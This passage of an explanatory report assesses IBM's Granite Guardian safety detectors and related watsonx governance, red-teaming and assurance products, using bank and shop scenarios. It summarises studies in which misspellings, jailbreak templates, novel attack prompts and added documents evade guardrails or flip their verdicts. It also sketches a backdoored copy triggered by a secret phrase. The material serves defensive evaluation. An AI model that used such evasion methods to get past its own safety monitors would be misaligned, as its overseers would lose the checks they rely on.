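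Bassani and Sanchez also tested how 15 models, including four Guardians, respond to altered and adversarial text. They used 100 very unsafe prompts from SimpleSafetyTests and 100 safe prompts as a control. To add typing errors, a program picked out the keywords in each prompt and made one error in each keyword, such as dropping a letter or replacing it with its neighbour on the keyboard.

The Guardian models generally caught more of the unsafe prompts than the others did, although the researchers found ways to evade every model they tested. But Guardian also flagged many more of the safe prompts once they were altered:

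| Safe prompts flagged | Guardian 3.0 2B | Guardian 3.0 8B | Guardian 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| One typing error per keyword | 40–62% | 7–27% | 10–27% | 0–2% |
| Keywords without vowels | 91% | 59% | 49% | 2% |
| Inside a jailbreak template | 22% | 53% | 45% | 8% |

The ranges cover different kinds of typing error. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that Guardian has learned to treat some departures from standard English as unsafe, whatever the text means. This may be a side effect of IBM's training data, which included many disguised harmful requests. If odd spelling appeared mainly in attacks, the detector could have learned to flag it.

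The typing errors matter most to the garden shop, because many customers type on a phone and misspell plant names, while few remove the vowels from their questions. Dyslexic customers and people writing in a second language could be refused more often than others. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning up the text first may help, so the shop could run a spelling checker before Guardian and compare the number of flags with and without it.

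It is less clear whether Guardian is wrong to flag a harmless question inside a jailbreak template, which is a prompt designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The shop may well want to know that someone used one. The answer depends on whether the shop asked Guardian to check for harm or for jailbreaking.

The control set is small, so a difference of two or three percentage points could be due to chance, but the jump from 1 percent to 10 percent or more is much less likely to be. The study predates versions 3.3 and 4.1, and IBM could repeat the experiment to check whether those versions have the same weakness.

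### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 935 were prompts that a guardrail should stop, and 510 were harmless. Most came from public datasets, but the study added 145 new ones. The table gives the share of prompts that six of the models classified correctly:

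| Model | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Guardian 3.3 came third overall but did better than the two leaders on the new prompts. It passed 88.0 percent of the harmless prompts and caught 77.1 percent of the harmful ones. At the same rates on the shop's 10,000 messages, about 6 percent of its flags would be correct, the same as for the first Guardian.

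The published totals imply that Guardian 3.3 caught about 82 percent of the harmful public prompts but only 43 to 50 percent of the harmful new ones. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, while the public ones included many harmless conversations. That difference does not explain the drop, because both rates count only harmful prompts.

The models may have seen some of the public prompts in training, or learned their style. The new prompts are also harder to label. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and an office manager might ask the same thing for good reasons. A guardrail that allows such a question has not clearly failed, even though expert annotators agreed closely on the labels.

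Young suggests that Guardian 3.2 5B may be a better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points on new prompts. This is a weak argument, since random guessing would show no drop at all. On the new prompts, Guardian 3.2 5B led version 3.3 by less than three points, well within the margin of error of about eight.

Guardian 3.2 5B also wrote a chatbot-style answer instead of a verdict in 11.1 percent of its responses, and some of these answers contained harmful material. Software that flags a message only when Guardian's response contains the word "yes" would let such messages through. The shop can avoid this by treating anything other than a clear "no" as a flag, and can protect customers by never showing them Guardian's output.

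The test set-up may have caused part of the problem. Young wrote instructions asking each model for a verdict, but IBM warns that Guardian can behave unexpectedly outside its prescribed template. The same model came third on GuardBench with an F1 of 84.8, which is hard to reconcile with 55.5 percent accuracy. Young's figures also suggest that the scoring program could not read many of the model's responses. The model stopped 49.9 percent of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5 percent, which leaves 37.6 percent without a clear verdict.

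### A test of version 4.1, and the effect of added documents

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares the current Guardian, both with and without reasoning, to other specialised detectors and to general models on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The company measured speed as well as accuracy, and published the instructions it gave each model. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the competing models, but says it did the analysis independently.

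Those instructions may have put Guardian at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis wrote its own broad criterion about the user's message instead of using IBM's built-in definition of harm. It also kept IBM's standard instruction to judge the assistant's last text, although the test contained no assistant text.

Artificial Analysis scored only single prompts and argues that future tests should also cover conversations and tool calls. Both matter to a shop whose chatbot can issue refunds. IBM's own score of 0.79 for tool calls is a starting point, but the shop should test Granite Guardian on its own tools.

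Long inputs can also change a guardrail's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) tested guardrails, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, on prompts combined with retrieved documents. The added text changed the verdict on 3 to 24 percent of prompts, depending on the model, averaging 10.9 percent. On average, 72 percent of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A model that was stable when checking prompts could be unstable when checking replies, so a customer would need to test the two separately.

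The garden shop can reduce this risk by having Guardian check each customer's message for harm before the shop adds any documents. The shop can then supply the returns policy only for the groundedness and relevance checks, which need it.

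## What IBM gives away, what it sells and what it vouches for

IBM gives away Granite Guardian, its catalogues of AI risks and its red-teaming tools. It sells guardrails, risk assessment software and security tests. It vouches for its Granite models with an audited certificate, digital signatures and protection against some lawsuits. A bank might use all of these for an assistant that answers customers' questions from documents about loans and fees.

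### What anyone can download

The Apache 2.0 licence lets the bank run Guardian 4.1 on its own servers, modify it and build it into products without paying IBM. The licence includes no warranty, so the bank bears the loss if Guardian misses an attack. The bank's developers would also have to host the model, send it each message in the right format, choose the criteria and decide what happens when it flags a message.

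The AI Risk Atlas, AI Atlas Nexus and ARES are also free, as are three sets of test questions listed in IBM's *Responsible Use Guide*, a handbook for businesses that use Granite. AttaQ, which IBM uses for its release threshold, has 1,402 questions. ProvoQ has 2,705 questions about stigmatised groups in the United States, and SocialStigmaQA has about 10,000 prompts that test for bias in simple social situations. A bank might find SocialStigmaQA especially useful, since biased answers about loans could break the law.

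Other companies have adopted Guardian. The software company WSO2 uses version 3.3 to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections in its AI gateway, which checks traffic between applications and language models. Mozilla.ai supports both the free model and IBM's paid service, which it describes in *watsonx Guardian*. These integrations are good evidence that outside developers find Guardian useful, but they don't show how many of their customers turn it on. Gauthier and Leist report more than 30 million downloads in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, but that figure covers the whole Granite family.

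IBM also advertises on its trust page that Granite is a Class III Open Model, the lowest of three classes in a Linux Foundation framework. IBM is right that many developers don't reach that class, but the highest class also requires a developer to release its training data.

### The filters in watsonx.ai

watsonx.ai is IBM's platform for building applications with AI models. Customers can use it in IBM's cloud or install it themselves. According to IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, it has three filters:

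| Filter | Text it checks | Default | Adjustable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, abuse and profanity | Messages and replies | On | Yes |
| Personal information | Messages and replies | Off | No, fixed at 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian | Messages only | Off | Yes |

A bank that pays for watsonx.ai and keeps the default settings gets a profanity filter but not Guardian, so a politely worded jailbreak would probably get through.

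The personal information filter looks for details such as phone numbers and email addresses, so at a bank it might reject a message from a customer who leaves a number and asks for a call. It might also delete the bank's own helpline number from a reply. The bank can turn the filter on for only customer messages or only replies, but can't make it less sensitive.

A reply that misstates a fee could be a bigger problem. IBM lists groundedness among the Guardian filter's criteria, but also says customers can use the filter only on user input. These statements conflict, because groundedness is a property of a reply. An earlier version of the documentation, IBM's *Removing harmful language from model input and output*, includes the restriction but not groundedness. IBM may have extended the list without updating the restriction. Unless its own tests show otherwise, the bank should assume this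 filter will not catch unsupported answers.

It is also unclear which version of Guardian the filter uses. In September 2026, IBM's *Foundation models in watsonx.ai* listed only one Guardian model, "granite-guardian-3-8b", although IBM had released version 4.1 for free in April. The filter's criteria include evasiveness and harm engagement, which Guardian didn't have until version 3.2, so the filter may run a newer model than the one listed. IBM lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 for customers who install the platform themselves.

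An old version may be good enough for detecting harmful text, but version 4.1 is clearly better at checking groundedness, checking tool calls and applying customers' own criteria. A paying customer may therefore get a worse detector for those last three tasks than someone who downloads Guardian for free.

For customers who install watsonx.ai themselves, one flagged message may also end a conversation. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, which covers version 2.2 of the software, still lists the Guardian filter as a beta feature. The filter reads the whole chat history, so it rejects every message after the first one it flags. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, almost 10 percent of harmless conversations would be blocked by the tenth message (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

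### How the bank lists its risks

watsonx.governance is IBM's product for managing AI risks, and IBM's *Solution components in Governance console* describes a risk library in it that comes from the AI Risk Atlas. The bank would assess its assistant in four steps, based on IBM's *Completing a risk assessment*:

1. An employee opens the record for the planned assistant and fills in a questionnaire about it.
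2. The software uses the answers to identify potential risks, such as prompt injection or the exposure of personal information.
3. The person responsible for each risk assesses it, then approves it or marks it as not applicable.
4. Once they have dealt with every risk, the employee sends the plan to other departments for review.

Two more questionnaires cover risks in the model itself, including biased training data, and risks such as hallucination that come from using a particular model for a particular purpose. Another helps the bank work out whether the EU AI Act applies and how strictly. An assistant that explains fees would probably face lighter rules than one that decides who gets a loan.

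The bank can then use the Model Risk Evaluation Engine to compare models. Cassagnol and Hind, in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*, explain that the engine calculates scores for a set of risks from the Atlas. It works on other companies' models as well as IBM's, and customers can add their own risks, test data and scoring methods. Staff can use the results to estimate each risk before and after safeguards.

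Many risks on the bank's list will have no matching detector, so employees have to deal with them. Guardian can check a reply for bias, but it can't determine whether the model's training data came from a lawful source or who is legally responsible for a bad answer.

### From thresholds to flags

Next, the bank has to turn some of the risks into automatic checks. In March 2026, *Building Trustworthy, Dependable AI at Scale* (Sosa, 2026) presented the Guardrail Manager, a part of watsonx.governance that can block a risky response or mask part of it. A bank with several assistants can define a rule once and reuse it for all of them.

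IBM also provides sample scripts for developers, described in IBM's *Real-Time Guardrails*. They cover ten safety measures and three measures of document-based answers, and customers can add their own. Most of the safety measures match Guardian's criteria. Each check leads to one of three outcomes:

- **Pass:** the customer sees the reply.
- **Flag:** the customer sees the reply, and the software records it for staff to review.
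- **Block:** the customer sees a standard fallback message instead.

The software blocks text that scores too high on a safety measure or too low on an answer-quality measure. Suppose the bank blocks replies that score below 0.5 for faithfulness to its documents and flags those between 0.5 and 0.7. The assistant tells a customer that the late payment fee is £5, but the fee in the document is £15. If the reply scores 0.3, the customer gets the fallback message, but if it scores 0.6, the customer sees the wrong fee, and staff may not notice until the customer has relied on it. The bank might therefore block replies that score below 0.7 when the question is about money.

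IBM's suggested starting points for Guardian differ. Its sample code for watsonx.ai sets the threshold at 0.4, but in its rough guide to Guardian scores, IBM suggests that a person review anything from 0.4 to 0.7. A jailbreak score of 0.5 would trigger the filter in the sample code but go to an employee under the guide. Spring AI Community's *Watsonx.ai moderation* has a default threshold of 0.5 for hate, abuse and profanity, but none for Guardian.

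IBM told Stanford CRFM that it does not log what customers send to models on watsonx, so the bank has to watch for attacks itself once the assistant is live. The sample scripts can keep an audit log, and watsonx.governance can send alerts when a measurement crosses a threshold, according to IBM's *Evaluation metrics*. Reno's *Evaluate and Monitor RAG in watsonx.governance* (2024) explains that, since version 2.0.1, the product can also score document-based answers without a correct answer to compare them with. This saves staff from writing reference answers, but the scores are estimates, so staff should still check a sample of replies.

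Some users have found the monitoring inadequate. In December 2025, a user asked IBM for a dashboard of passed and blocked content because there was no central view of how the guardrails performed (IBM Ideas Portal, *Guardrails Dashboard*, 2025). IBM marked the request as planned for a future release. Another user, citing inconsistent enforcement and difficult audits, asked for a Guardrail Manager that several teams could share (IBM Ideas Portal, *Guardrail Manager as a Shared Service with Logical Isolation within a region*, 2026). Two anonymous requests are weak evidence of how common these problems are, but a large bank would probably need both features.

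### Paying IBM to attack the system

The bank can also hire X-Force Red to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. IBM divides the team's AI testing service into four areas, which IBM's *X-Force Red Penetration Testing Services* still listed in August 2026. At the bank, they might include:

- **Applications:** the assistant, its system prompt and the documents it reads
- **Platforms:** the servers and software that run the model
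- **Development pipelines:** the systems that the bank uses to train or update models
- **Models:** the language model itself

The testers use automated and manual methods to simulate direct and indirect prompt injections, tampering with training data, and attempts to copy a model or find out what data it was trained on. The bank can commission tests before and after it launches the assistant, according to IBM's *X-Force Red offensive security services*.

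Chris Thompson, who leads X-Force Red, argues that companies give too little attention to the systems around a model, which often have access to their most valuable data. This is a good reason to test those systems as well as prompts. If an attacker broke into the bank's document store and changed the list of fees, the assistant would repeat the false fees and Guardian would correctly judge the replies to be grounded.

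### Who is responsible for what

IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* (October 2024) describes the company's own work as vetting training data, training models to behave safely, testing them and acting on feedback. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* says the company has about 80 policies on how Granite should answer questions about sensitive topics. IBM's researchers generate training examples for each policy, run Granite through safety benchmarks and create new examples for the gaps they find.

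IBM expects customers to add their own safeguards. The guide warns that "Effective risk mitigation does not mean zero risk" and recommends several layers of protection with different weaknesses, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Customers also remain responsible for their own legal duties. IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* suggests dividing the work among an owner, developers, a tester, a risk officer and engineers, though one person can have several roles.

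The bank has to test Guardian before using it with Spanish-speaking customers, because the model was trained on English. IBM also requires the bank to test any criteria it writes itself, such as a ban on promising loan approval. IBM recommends the main Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks but also offers Guardian as a live filter in watsonx.ai, so the bank should measure how much delay the filter adds before turning it on.

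The guide says little about what happens when someone discovers a new attack. IBM promises to collect and prioritise feedback, but sets no deadline for fixing a weakness or warning customers. A bank that needs such deadlines would have to negotiate them in its contract.

### What the assurances cover

IBM's three main assurances address different problems:

| Assurance | What it covers | What it leaves out |
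|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 certificate | How IBM manages the development of its Granite language models | How often attacks succeed |
| Digital signature | Whether model files came from IBM unchanged | Whether the model is safe |
| Indemnity | Intellectual-property claims over IBM's models on watsonx | Losses from a jailbreak or wrong answer |

ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. An accredited auditor, Schellman, checked IBM's policies, data practices and safeguards against it. The process took less than three months, and Schellman found no departures from the standard. IBM also gave Schellman direct access to Granite's training data, as it does for almost no one else outside the company.

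The certificate is good evidence that IBM has organised procedures for building Granite, but poor evidence that Granite resists attacks, because the standard sets no maximum jailbreak rate. Gauthier and Leist describe IBM's tests against real-world threats as going "beyond certification requirements". They say the certificate covers Granite language models and present Guardian separately, so the bank should ask IBM whether the certificate also covers Guardian.

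A digital signature shows only whether a copy of Guardian matches the files IBM released. Suppose an attacker offers a copy altered to answer "no" whenever a message contains a secret phrase. A verification program that checks the files against IBM's signature would reject that copy. It would accept a genuine copy of Guardian 3.1, even though that model wrongly flags many misspelled messages. The bank has to run the check itself, and IBM still calls model signing experimental. If the bank retrains Guardian on its own data, the new files will no longer match IBM's signature.

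IBM (2023) announced its first client protections for watsonx models in September 2023. They include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the costs of certain legal claims. For its own models, including Granite, IBM does not cap its liability for intellectual-property claims or ask customers to indemnify it in return. IBM's *Models* extends the protection to the models' output, but caps it for other companies' models.

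ITPro's *IBM just launched powerful new open source AI models* describes IBM's indemnity as covering Granite models on watsonx.ai for enterprise clients. If a bank's Granite assistant reproduced part of a copyrighted mortgage guide and the publisher sued, the indemnity might help the bank, depending on its contract. It would not help a customer who lost money because the assistant misquoted an interest rate. The Apache licence gives no such protection to a bank that downloads the same model for free. The indemnity is less valuable for Guardian than for a chatbot, because Guardian's "yes" or "no" answers are unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright.

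### IBM's commercial interest

IBM defines the risks, sells software to manage them and publishes many of the scores for its own detectors. Some people are involved in more than one of these activities. Michael Hind co-wrote both the AI Risk Atlas paper and the announcement of the Model Risk Evaluation Engine. Kush Varshney, who also co-wrote the paper, sits on IBM's AI Ethics Board and is responsible for innovations in watsonx.governance. Experts on AI risk are obvious people to design products for managing it, so this overlap is not evidence of wrongdoing. But IBM does benefit when customers worry about the risks it catalogues.

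IBM's marketing shows this interest. Its article on X-Force Red's AI tests opens with a survey by IBM's own research institute, in which 96 percent of executives said that generative AI makes a security breach likely within three years. Its article ranking attacks on AI ends by promoting Guardium AI Security, a separate product from Guardian. (IBM itself has confused the two, calling the detectors "Granite Guardium" in *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025).) On its trust page, IBM introduces Guardian 4.1 and then advertises six places in the GuardBench top ten, but older versions earned all six.

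In 2024, IBM also claimed that Guardian offered the most comprehensive detection of risks and harms on the market. That depends on which risks are counted, and a company that writes its own list can easily build a product that covers most of it.

Some evidence also suggests that IBM has not shaped the catalogue only to sell products. The AI Risk Atlas includes environmental damage and poor working conditions for the people who help train AI, which no guardrail can fix. AI Atlas Nexus links to other organisations' catalogues. In its ranking of attacks, IBM plays down some threats it could have used to frighten customers. For example, it says a thief skilled enough to copy a company's model would probably find it easier to download an open one and customise it.

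Open release is the strongest point in IBM's favour. IBM argues that open models attract more scrutiny, which makes it more likely that someone will find and fix their weaknesses. Omdia likewise expects Granite's licence to encourage scrutiny and contributions from outside developers. Guardian has at least attracted the scrutiny. Bassani and Sanchez tested it on misspelled text, and Young tested it on new attacks. Both sets of results were unflattering, and IBM could not have stopped anyone from publishing them.

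IBM keeps some training data and test results private, and the free model doesn't show how well the filters in watsonx.ai work, especially when the version is unclear. But the bank can run Guardian and a competitor's open detector on a few hundred of its own customers' messages before deciding whether to buy anything from IBM. This would take only some computing and staff time.
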